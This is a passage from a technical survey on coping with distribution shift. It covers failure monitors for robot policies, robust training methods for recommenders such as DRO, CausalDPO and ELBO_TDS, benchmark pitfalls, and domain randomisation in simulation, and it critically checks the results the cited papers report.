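A constant threshold works poorly when scores normally change during a task. Suppose successful rollouts average a score of 2 while the arm approaches an object and 6 while it makes contact. A constant threshold might have to be 9 to avoid false alarms during contact, so it would miss a suspicious score of 7 during the approach. Functional conformal prediction uses a threshold that changes over time. In its simplest form, the threshold is $\mu_t+q$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at step $t$. The margin $q$ comes from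 applying the procedure above to each rollout's largest excess over $\mu_t$. With $q=3$, the thresholds are 5 during the approach and 9 during contact.

The guarantee holds only if new rollouts resemble the calibration set, and under distribution shift they do not. Suppose the highest scores of successful rollouts follow a normal distribution, and low sun raises all of them by one standard deviation without making the robot fail. The false alarm rate then rises from 10% to 39%. A shift that lowers the scores would instead cause the monitor to miss failures. Calibration therefore guarantees a limit on false alarms only in normal conditions, although engineers most need the monitor in unusual ones.

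### Comparing successive plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel from two detectors, one for erratic behaviour and one for lack of progress. The first uses the overlap between successive action chunks. Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions, executes eight, and then predicts 16 more. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the old plan goes left around an obstacle and the new one goes right, the robot may hit it.

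Two plans can also differ by chance, because these policies choose randomly among reasonable actions. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of plans each time and measures the distance $\hat{D}$ between the two distributions, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy from the section on two-sample tests. Its score after $j$ rounds of planning is the sum

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat{D}(\bar\pi_{i},\tilde\pi_{i+1})$$

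where $\bar\pi_i$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions in plan $i$, and $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ is the distribution of the same actions in the next plan. Adding up the distances helps to detect slight but persistent jitter. It also means that a slow rollout accumulates a higher score than a fast one, even if both succeed. The threshold comes from the final scores of successful rollouts, so this detector needs no examples of failure.

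A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. Sentinel detects such failures by sending a vision-language model a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and outputs "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled, but it's too long for one about to hit something.

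In tests with diffusion policies in simulation and on physical robots, Sentinel detected over 97% of failures. Its two detectors together found 18% more failures than either detector alone. Drawing batches of plans took little time for these policies, but it takes a lot of computation for large VLA models.

### Novelty and uncertain actions

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a method developed at the Toyota Research Institute that treats failure as a departure from successful experience. It computes a score using a network trained only on successful data. The network's inputs are features of the latest two observations and, in some versions, the planned actions. Xu and colleagues compared several scores and found logpZO the most effective.

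The logpZO score uses a normalizing flow, a network trained to transform observations from successful rollouts into random noise with a standard normal distribution. The score is the squared length of the noise vector, $\lVert Z\rVert^2$. With 100 dimensions, familiar observations score about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a score of 180 would be very unusual. Another score, random network distillation, uses a network trained to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random parameters. The copy is accurate on inputs like those in training, so a large difference between the two outputs suggests an unfamiliar input.

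FAIL-Detect then applies a threshold that changes over time. It runs faster than Sentinel's comparison of plans because it needs no extra samples from the policy, and Xu and colleagues report that it also detected failures earlier and more accurately. Their tests on a physical robot included folding a towel that started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, and wiping up a spill with a green towel when all the training towels were white or grey. The robot occasionally succeeded in these conditions, so an alarm for every unfamiliar input would sometimes have been false.

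FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) adds a measure of how widely the policy's sampled actions are spread. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes FIPER as combining observation novelty with the entropy of action chunks, both calibrated on successful rollouts. The entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$. Ten similar plans form one group and have an entropy of 0, while five plans to the left and five to the right have an entropy of 0.69. High entropy alone isn't a sign of failure if both directions are safe, and novelty alone may be harmless, so each signal can correct the other's false alarms. Sampling several plans at every step makes this kind of monitor slower than FAIL-Detect on a large model.

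### Hidden states of the policy

SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLA model's internal activity to predict failure. According to *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a small network takes the policy's hidden vector $h_t$ from just before its final layer and outputs a risk of failure, $r_t = f_\phi(h_t)$. The VLA model itself doesn't change. Engineers train the small network on successful and failed rollouts, then set a time-varying threshold by conformal calibration.

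SAFE is fast. In timing tests by Zhu and colleagues, one version took 1.7 milliseconds to compute a score after 30 actions and 3.2 milliseconds after 60, while OpenVLA took about 179 milliseconds to choose each action. However, failed rollouts for training are hard to collect, and a monitor trained on one set of failures may miss other kinds.

The training labels are also inaccurate because SAFE labels a whole rollout as a success or a failure. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the correct grasp also counts as failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train a detector with a two-part loss. The first part pushes the highest score in a failed rollout above the highest score in a successful one by a margin. The second finds the point where the score rises most sharply and makes the average score higher after that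 point than before it. Both parts need only one label per rollout.

Park and colleagues compared their detector with the signals the other monitors use. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so a monitor that always raises an alarm scores 50.

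| Score | OpenVLA, seen tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, seen tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.0 | 51.3 | 78.8 | 63.4 |
| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | 65.8 | 54.5 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| Sentinel (plan consistency only) | 66.5 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 49.0 |
| Action entropy (apparently FIPER's) | 60.7 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 60.9 |
| SAFE | 82.3 | 77.5 | 87.0 | 80.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 89.2 |

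Novelty scores were much less accurate on new tasks, where even a successful rollout looks unfamiliar. Uncertainty measures based on OpenVLA's action probabilities scored between 49 and 53, no better than chance. Monitors based on hidden states did best, but the developers of one of them ran the comparison. They also tested parts of Sentinel and FIPER instead of the complete monitors. Because OpenVLA predicts only one action at a time, they had to compare actions at neighbouring steps instead of overlapping plans.

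The ranking was less clear on a physical arm. With π0.5 on kitchen tasks, logpZO scored 89.5 and SAFE scored 78.4 on tasks from training. On tasks with cubes, SAFE scored 99.2, but its score fell to 79.7 on new tasks.

Park and colleagues also tested an open vision-language model that judged the video at every step. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement and had a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with one millisecond and 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek. However, the vision-language model needed no training on failures, and a single "failure" judgement anywhere in the video triggered its alarm.

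### Predicting failure under shifted conditions

Shifts also include changes other than new tasks, such as a moved camera or different lighting. Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus, and 751 of the 1,400 rollouts with these changes succeeded. A robot that stopped whenever it detected one of these shifts would therefore have interrupted more successful rollouts than failed ones. Rollouts failed most often with camera changes (77.5%) and least often with layout changes (27.5%).

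VLA-Scope monitors a robot in two stages. Before the robot moves, one classifier uses features of the first image and the instruction to decide whether the input is out of distribution (OOD), and another identifies the kind of change. If the input is OOD, a logistic regression estimates the risk of failure. It runs after every action, starting from the tenth, and uses the kind of change, 14 measures of the robot's actions so far, and a running average of the policy's hidden states.

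The out-of-distribution (OOD) classifier had an ROC-AUC of 0.945. It detected every camera change but only 61% of layout changes, and raised false alarms on 6.2% of normal inputs. Its training data included examples of all seven kinds of change. A simpler score, the similarity to the nearest normal input, needed no such examples and had an ROC-AUC of 0.818. That figure is probably a better guide to performance on unforeseen changes.

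The table shows how well the second stage predicted failure in all 1,400 shifted rollouts. An alarm means an estimated risk of at least 50%.

| Actions executed | ROC-AUC | Failures with an alarm | Successes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.685 | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| 30 | 0.768 | 58.1% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0.850 | 70.7% | 12.5% |
| Any point from 10 to 60 | – | 83.5% | 50.7% |

On the same rollouts, two versions of SAFE reached ROC-AUCs of 0.806 and 0.741 after 60 actions. VLA-Scope's false alarm rate of 12.5% applies to a robot that checks the risk only once, after the 60th action. A robot that stops at the first alarm would interrupt half of the rollouts that would have succeeded. Conformal calibration on the highest score of each rollout would limit these interruptions, but the monitor would miss more failures.

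The two-stage design also misses some failures. The OOD classifier labeled 216 of the shifted rollouts as normal, and 45 of them failed without receiving a risk estimate. Zhu and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation with a single policy. They held out one task at a time but trained on every kind of change, so the results don't show how well the monitor would predict failures caused by a new kind of change.

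SAFECAST adds altered rollouts to SAFE's training and calibration data, with the aim of making SAFE more reliable under shift. To produce these rollouts, Rajaprakash and colleagues reran the policy with extra objects in the scene, reworded instructions, or both. The table shows the average F1 score over a range of alarm levels. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, and a score of 1 is perfect.

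| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the physical arm both did worse than constant alarms. F1 does not count successful rollouts that correctly raise no alarm, so frequent alarms score well when many rollouts fail, as about 58% did in that setting. The paper also reports ROC-AUC, but its calculation gives constant alarms a score of 0, so the usual reference point of 0.5 doesn't apply. The altered rollouts help only if their changes resemble those the robot later meets, and they do not restore the conformal guarantee for other changes.

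*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how a monitor can have an excellent ROC-AUC and still be impractical. Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered OpenVLA's success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a logistic regression on the policy's internal activity to recognise the last steps before a failure. It ranked these steps above earlier ones within failed rollouts with an ROC-AUC of 0.972. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied under small changes to the image reached only 0.496.

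When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image sideways instead, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.689. With a normal image, the monitor gave an average of 3.3 warnings per rollout, although warnings were active only 2.6% of the time. The threshold was the 95th percentile of individual step scores, which allows many brief warnings in a long rollout. Calibrating on each rollout's highest score avoids this. Even the figure of 0.972 may be too high, because the training and test rollouts used the same tasks and starting positions.

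### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm can make the robot stop, slow down, ask a person for help or switch to a simpler controller. The best choice depends on the loss each response causes and how much time remains. If stopping causes a loss $c$ and would prevent a failure that causes a loss $L$, the robot should stop when the probability of failure exceeds $c/L$. For example, if checking a stopped robot takes one minute and cleaning up after a failure takes 20, the robot should stop when the risk is above 5%. This calculation requires a risk estimate that matches the true frequency of failure, which a high ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee.

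Stopping is the simplest response, and Sentinel stops the robot when either of its detectors raises an alarm. But a stationary robot keeps receiving nearly the same image, so the score may stay high until someone intervenes. The system needs a rule for when to resume.

Slowing the robot down gives the monitor more time. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the monitor runs every 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the arm by 5 m/s every second. The arm can travel 10 cm before the alarm and another 2.5 cm while braking, for a total of 12.5 cm. At half the speed, the total is 5.6 cm. But a slower movement may itself be unlike the demonstrations, and some tasks, such as tossing a parcel into a bin, only work at full speed.

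When a monitor raises an alarm, a person can take control, correct the movement or confirm that nothing is wrong. False alarms limit how well this works. Suppose a robot attempts 200 tasks a day and would fail at ten. A monitor that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of the other tasks produces nine correct alarms and 19 false ones. The person may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Interventions can also supply new training data, as in HG-DAgger. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method that traces failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them, which helps engineers decide what data to remove or add.

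Farid and colleagues suggest that a drone in unfamiliar surroundings could switch to a very conservative policy. This might be a simpler controller that flies slowly and keeps far from every obstacle. Switching helps only if the shift doesn't affect the fallback controller too. If glare has blinded the camera, a fallback that relies on the same camera will also fail, but one that uses a distance sensor may still work.

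Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may topple over. An arm that loses power can drop what it is carrying, so it may have to keep holding its position. A car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind. A Waymo car approaching a flooded road would also have faced that risk if it had stopped instead of driving through the water. In such cases, the robot has to reach a safe state before it stops, for example by landing or pulling over to the roadside, so the alarm has to come early enough to allow this.

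## Training recommenders for shifts that have not yet happened

Monitoring and retraining respond to a shift only after it has begun. Several methods therefore change how the model is trained to make it less sensitive to the next shift. They have no data from the future, so each assumes something about how the future may differ from the logged data.

### Optimising for the worst mix of users

Instead of the average loss on the log, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions $Q$ within a set distance of the training distribution:

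$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P_{\text{train}})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest shift to prepare for. With a radius of zero, DRO is the same as ordinary training.

Suppose a shop chooses one number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for how prominently it shows new releases. Group A, 90% of the users in the log, prefers 0 and has a loss of $\theta^2$. Group B, the other 10%, prefers 1 and has a loss of $(1-\theta)^2$. Ordinary training gives $\theta = 0.1$, which suits group A much better. If group B's share could rise to 30%, the worst mix is the one with 30% from group B, because that group has the higher loss. DRO therefore minimises $0.7\theta^2+0.3(1-\theta)^2$, which gives $\theta = 0.3$.

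| Training prepares for | $\theta$ | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Average with 10% B | Average with 30% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% B (ordinary training) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Up to 30% B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Any mix | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lowers the loss if group B grows to 30%, but raises it if the mix stays the same. Too large a radius can remove the benefit. If B makes up 30%, a model trained to handle any mix does no better than one trained the ordinary way, and at 10% it does much worse.

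DRO is also sensitive to noise. Accidental clicks are hard to predict, so they have high losses and DRO gives them more weight. In *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added fake interactions to Yelp2018, a log of business reviews. They used LightGCN, a standard recommender that treats users and items as a network and computes each one's vector from those of its neighbours. DRO gave the fake interactions too much weight, and once more than 20% of the data were noise, LightGCN did worse with DRO than without it.

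Their own method, DRGO, tries to limit this effect:

1. A network turns the users and items into vectors. A diffusion model adds random noise to the vectors and learns to remove it, which should also weaken the influence of accidental clicks.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the users into groups. Five groups worked best.
3. Training gives more weight to groups with high losses, within a set distance of a reference distribution built from the best-connected 10% of users and items.
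4. An extra term in the objective, $-\beta\sum_i w_i\log w_i$, rewards equal weights $w_i$.

Without the distance limit, the extra term would make the weights proportional to $e^{L_i/\beta}$, where $L_i$ is the loss of group $i$. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, and the third is mostly noise. With $\beta = 0.5$ the noisy group gets 65% of the weight, and with $\beta = 2$ it gets 41%. But the term would limit the weight of a group of real users with a loss of 1.0 just as much, and DRO is meant to help those users.

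Earlier DRO recommenders measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if $Q$ contains anything that never occurs in training. DRGO uses the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed form of the earth mover's distance, which stays finite in that case. But in practice DRGO only reweights groups of existing users, so its worst case still contains only behaviour that is in the log.

The table shows recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20. Food is a log of recipe reviews, and SimGCL is a version of LightGCN that adds random noise to the vectors during training.

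| Model | Food, shift over time | Yelp2018, shift in popularity |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 4.04% | 0.35% |
| SimGCL | 4.14% | 1.06% |
| DRGO without diffusion | 4.48% | 1.40% |
| DRGO without the equal-weights term | 4.76% | 1.41% |
| DRGO | 4.97% | 1.68% |

DRGO did best, but the shift still hurt its performance considerably. Its recall was 12.05% on a Yelp2018 test set without a shift in popularity.

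Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful. On unshifted Food data, DRGO's recall is 5.30% for the top 10 recommendations and 5.24% for the top 20, but under the usual definition recall can't fall as the list gets longer. The paper also claims a 1.7% gain in recall on unshifted data from the Chinese review site Douban, but in its table the earlier method AdvInfoNCE scores higher, at 6.22% against DRGO's 5.98%.

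### Keeping relations that hold everywhere

Invariant learning divides the log into environments, such as ordinary weeks and sale weeks, and keeps only the relations that hold in all of them. Suppose a "bestseller" badge predicts purchases with an error rate of 10% in ordinary weeks and 20% in sale weeks. A match with the user's earlier purchases has an error rate of 25% in both. Ordinary training prefers the badge, whose average error is 15%. V-REx, a well-known invariant method, also penalises differences between environments:

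$$\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e+\lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_E)$$

where $R_e$ is the loss in environment $e$. The badge's error rates have a variance of 0.0025, so V-REx prefers the match if $\lambda$ is above 40. This pays off if the badge later becomes misleading. If it doesn't, the model has given up a useful signal and makes 10 percentage points more errors.

Logs rarely label their environments, so many methods infer them by clustering. This is the weakest step, because the log alone doesn't show which division is right. If the clusters in the example separated phone users from laptop users, and both groups had the same mix of ordinary and sale weeks, the badge's error would be 15% in each cluster. The variance would then be zero, and V-REx would keep the badge. If the clusters instead separated people with different tastes, the penalty could remove real preferences.

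Causal methods describe the same problem in terms of confounders, outside factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. During COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together. Suppose 30% of customers bought fitness equipment in lockdown and 5% at other times, regardless of whether they bought masks. If 80% of mask buyers in the log bought during lockdown, then 25% of mask buyers also bought fitness equipment, and a model may conclude that masks predict an interest in exercise. Backdoor adjustment instead averages over environments by how common each one is overall:

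$$p(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_e p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e)$$

The notation $do(x)$ means that $x$ is set from outside instead of observed. If lockdown covers 20% of the log, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. This figure is the same for customers who didn't buy masks, so buying masks no longer predicts anything.

### CausalDPO for generative recommenders

Engineers often finish training generative recommenders, in which a language model produces the next item, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example contains a history $x$, an item $y^+$ that the user chose and an item $y^-$ that they didn't. The loss compares the model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen earlier version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

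$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the earlier version. The loss falls when the model makes the chosen item more likely relative to the other. The model can lower the loss by using any feature that is more common among chosen items, including popularity. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* that models trained with DPO recommended popular items more often than before and unpopular ones less often.

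CausalDPO infers environments during training. It compresses the language model's internal vector for each example, clusters the vectors in each batch, and divides each example among the clusters, giving nearer ones a larger share. An example at distances 1 and 2 from two cluster centres belongs 73% to the nearer cluster and 27% to the other. CausalDPO then penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between the model's outputs in different clusters. This lengthened training by about 20%.

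The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct item was in the top ten. SASRec is a conventional recommender from 2018 that does not use a language model.

| Data and shift | SASRec | Best other method | CausalDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp2018, popularity | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| MovieLens-10M, time | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Book-Crossing, exposure | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The main reported result is an average relative gain of 17.17% over the best competitor on each measure, but the absolute gains are small. On MovieLens-10M, a log of film ratings, a gain of 0.06 percentage points means six more correct lists in 10,000. The paper's text gives an average relative gain of 24.06% on this data set, but the scores in its table imply 15.8%.

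Zhao and colleagues accept that CausalDPO's clusters may not match the true confounders, but argue that the penalty still reduces noise specific to each cluster. In visualisations, the clusters corresponded roughly to item popularity on Yelp2018 and to time periods on MovieLens. The researchers had shifted these factors in the tests, so the result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that clustering would find an unknown cause. The penalty can also do harm if the clusters separate users with regular habits from others, because a model should be more confident about the regular users and the penalty discourages that difference in confidence.

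The paper's theoretical bound doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the bound includes the distance between the training environments and future ones. CausalDPO can't measure or reduce that distance, since its penalty only makes the training clusters more alike.

### Training on realistic fluctuations

Engineers can avoid inferring environments if they know how the inputs usually vary. In *ELBO_TDS*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a method that the online marketplace Shopee uses in product search. They first measured how features in a production log changed over time. For most items, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the three-day average click rate was below 4. They also compared the distributions of categorical features on different days. Features changed noticeably from day to day, but the changes did not build up much over the period.

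The researchers conclude that, over short periods, features fluctuate around a stable core. But a coefficient of variation of 4 is a generous limit, because an item with an average click rate of 2% could have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and still count as stable.

ELBO_TDS trains on copies of each example that imitate these fluctuations, four per example in the main tests:

- It sorts numerical features such as click rates into bins and moves a value up or down by at most two bins.
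- It hides items in a user's purchase history with a probability of 20%.
- It replaces the embeddings of categories such as brands with zeros, also with a probability of 20%.

Only a random subset of features changes in each copy, so that the copies remain realistic. Let $x$ be the original features, $y$ the user's reaction, $z$ the vector that the network computes, and $s$ the stable characteristics that all copies of an example share. The method's name refers to the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which in simplified form is

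$$\log p(x,y\mid s)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)+\log p(y\mid z)+\log p(z\mid s)-\log q(z\mid x)\big]$$

where $q(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of vectors that the network produces for $x$. With normal distributions of fixed variance, the last term is constant, and the terms for $x$ and $z$ become squared errors. This gives the training loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}})$$

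- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the unaltered example.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ is the squared distance between each copy's vector and the average over all copies. It teaches the network to ignore the fluctuations.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the squared error when a second network reconstructs the features from the vector.

Without the reconstruction term, the network could reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ by giving everyone nearly the same vector. Two people who both like iPhones would then look alike, even if one always buys the newest model and the other waits for a discount. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.001 on the commercial log and 5 or 10 on a much smaller public data set.

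The table shows ROC-AUC on a 13-day commercial log, with the last day used for testing. IRM is another invariant method. SSL4Rec* trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same example without reconstructing it.

| Training method | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8001 | 0.8895 |
| IRM | 0.7803 | 0.8430 |
| V-REx | 0.7833 | 0.8452 |
| SSL4Rec* | 0.7993 | 0.8882 |
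| ELBO_TDS | 0.8036 | 0.8925 |

Both invariant methods did much worse than ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues point out that no natural time window separates one environment from the next, and that returning to old data can cause overfitting. On the commercial log, altering the numerical features helped ELBO_TDS most, and altering the categories helped it least.

Results on the public data set, KuaiRand-1K, are harder to interpret. ELBO_TDS raised ROC-AUC for predicting likes from 0.905 to 0.911. But when the researchers calculated ROC-AUC separately for each user and averaged the results, it was only 0.519, compared with 0.509 for ordinary training. The models distinguished users who give many likes from those who give few, but were barely better than chance at predicting which videos a given user would like.

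Shopee also tested the method on live traffic for two weeks. The control system used incremental training, and the test system added ELBO_TDS at two stages of ranking. ELBO_TDS raised sales value per user by 2.33% and relevance, as judged by human raters, by 0.2%. When a major promotion abruptly changed users' behaviour, the control system's accuracy fell sharply, while the test system's accuracy fell less and recovered sooner.

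This is stronger evidence than an offline score because the method was compared with a system that already retrained on recent data. But the developers reported the result themselves and gave neither the number of users nor a confidence interval. The method also prepares a model only for fluctuations like those the researchers imitate, and they leave learning the fluctuations from data to future work. The extra computation is mainly in training, which took 62% longer per batch with four copies. Using one copy added almost no time and gave about the same accuracy.

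### Limiting the share of bad recommendations

Some predictions will be wrong after a shift, so selective methods show only the recommendations with enough evidence behind them. In *GenCAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad items among those shown.

GenCAR prepares a ranking model for a specified new environment. It separates a user's stable preferences from temporary influences, and a language model suggests items that would suit those stable preferences in the new environment. GenCAR drops suggestions too far from the user's preferences and trains on the rest. The language model also scores how well items suit users, and GenCAR labels any user-item pair that scores below 0.85 as bad. A smaller network learns to predict these labels, so the site doesn't need the language model when it answers requests.

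To decide what to show, GenCAR uses a form of conformal calibration. It compares each candidate with $n_0$ bad pairs set aside for this purpose:

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of bad pairs that score at least as high}}{1+n_0}$$

A low value is evidence that the candidate is good. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $N$ candidates from lowest to highest value and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k/N$. GenCAR then shows the first $k$ candidates. For example, if five candidates have values of 0.02, 0.10, 0.17, 0.40 and 0.80, and the site accepts a false discovery rate of $\alpha = 0.3$, the limits $\alpha k/N$ are 0.06, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30, so GenCAR shows the first three. If every value is above its limit, GenCAR shows nothing.

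The guarantee limits only disagreement with the language model's labels, which may differ from what users think. It applies to all recommendations in a batch together, so a few users could receive most of the bad ones. As with robot monitors, an unforeseen shift can break the guarantee, because the bad pairs used for calibration must resemble bad candidates in the new environment. The guarantee also requires that the scores not depend on each other in certain ways. A stricter version allows any dependence by dividing $\alpha$ by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$. For $N = 1{,}376$ candidates, this lowers $\alpha$ from 0.3 to about 0.038.

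With $\alpha = 0.3$, the actual share of bad items was between 4.8% and 19.5% on five data sets, but GenCAR kept only 1.2% to 6.8% of the candidates. On Coat, the data set of coat ratings, it kept 16 of 1,376 candidates, and three of those were bad. In another test, on Amazon book data with $\alpha = 0.1$, 26.5% of the selected items were bad. Calibrating separately for items of different popularity reduced this to 1.2%. The failure shows that the guarantee depends heavily on how closely the calibration data resemble the candidates.

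Wang and colleagues tested GenCAR's ranking separately, before any selection. On Coat, adding the language model's suggestions raised recall in the top ten from 6.4% to 7.6%. Adding the same number of random items instead had little effect, so the content of the suggestions mattered. But plain matrix factorization reached 7.3%, and it matched GenCAR's recall of 12.4% in the top 20.

### How benchmarks create a shift

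Most of these results come from public data sets that researchers have split to imitate a shift. The splits used to test DRGO are typical. For a popularity shift, Zhao and colleagues draw a test set in which all items are about equally common and train on the rest, where a few items dominate. Recommending unpopular items more often improves a method's score on this test, but real shifts rarely make every item equally popular. The same method could still do badly when one set of popular items replaces another.

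For a shift over time, they test on the latest 20% of each user's interactions. This lets information from the future into the training data. If one user's last reviews are from March and another user's training data run until June, the model can learn what became popular in June before it predicts the March reviews. Shopee's test avoids this by using the same final day for everyone.

The exposure split for DRGO is more realistic. It uses KuaiRec, a data set in which a group of users watched almost every video in a fixed collection, so the test set doesn't depend on what a recommender showed them. Such data are rare. CausalDPO's exposure test uses a synthetic "fully exposed" version of Book-Crossing. The original log covers only about one in 66,000 user-book pairs, so the test probably relies on artificial reactions.

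Unequal tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. The DRGO researchers tuned seven settings of their own method, including the radius. They tuned competing methods within the ranges from those methods' original papers, which may not suit the new splits. They report that a radius of 0.05 worked best but don't say whether they chose it on validation data or on the shifted test data. Choosing it on the test data would give DRGO information about the shift that no real system has.

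Methods designed for shift often perform worse than simple ones when tested by researchers who did not develop them. The table shows recall in the top ten recommendations from the GenCAR study. InvCF and CDR try to separate stable preferences from popularity or changing circumstances, and CausalDiffRec is an earlier method from the group that developed DRGO.

| Method | MovieLens-100K, shift over time | Coat, exposure shift |
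|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| InvCF | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| CDR | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| CausalDiffRec | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Similarly, in the DRGO study's test of a popularity shift on Douban, the earlier DRO method DR-GNN had a recall of 0.38%, compared with 0.49% for LightGCN. The published scores don't show whether these methods work only on certain data or the later researchers tuned them poorly.

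ELBO_TDS is the only one of the four new methods with a reported test on live users. The public benchmarks also compare models trained once on a fixed log, whereas a company could retrain every day. A method that beats an old LightGCN model after a shift may therefore be no better than a LightGCN model retrained that day.

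## Preparing and adapting robot policies for changed conditions

Logged data limits the shifts that engineers can prepare a recommender for. Robot engineers have more freedom because they can simulate a slippery floor, a heavy payload or a red lamp without risk to the robot. They can also design a policy that adjusts while it runs, or train it further on its own attempts.

### Randomising the simulator

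Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, so that the real world falls within the range of training conditions. At the start of each simulated attempt, the software draws new values for a set of parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients, from a distribution $p(\xi)$. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives the objective as

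$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\mathcal{P}_\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_\xi$ is the simulator's physics with parameters $\xi$, $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The inner average is over rollouts with one set of parameters, and the outer average is over all sets. The policy therefore learns to do well on average over the range of parameters, whereas distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst mix.

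*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2020) distinguishes two forms of randomisation. Visual randomisation varies features such as textures and lighting, so a policy can't rely on the colour of one table. Dynamics randomisation varies the physics. An early example is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), in which a robot arm had to move a puck. The researchers randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. They also varied the time between actions at every step, as a simple model of delay.

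*OmniH2O* (2024) applies the same idea to a humanoid robot. Its simulator draws friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.1 and scales the mass of each body part by 0.7 to 1.3. It also pushes the robot every five seconds and delays commands by 20 to 60 milliseconds. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s would stop 2 cm farther along with the longest delay than with the shortest.

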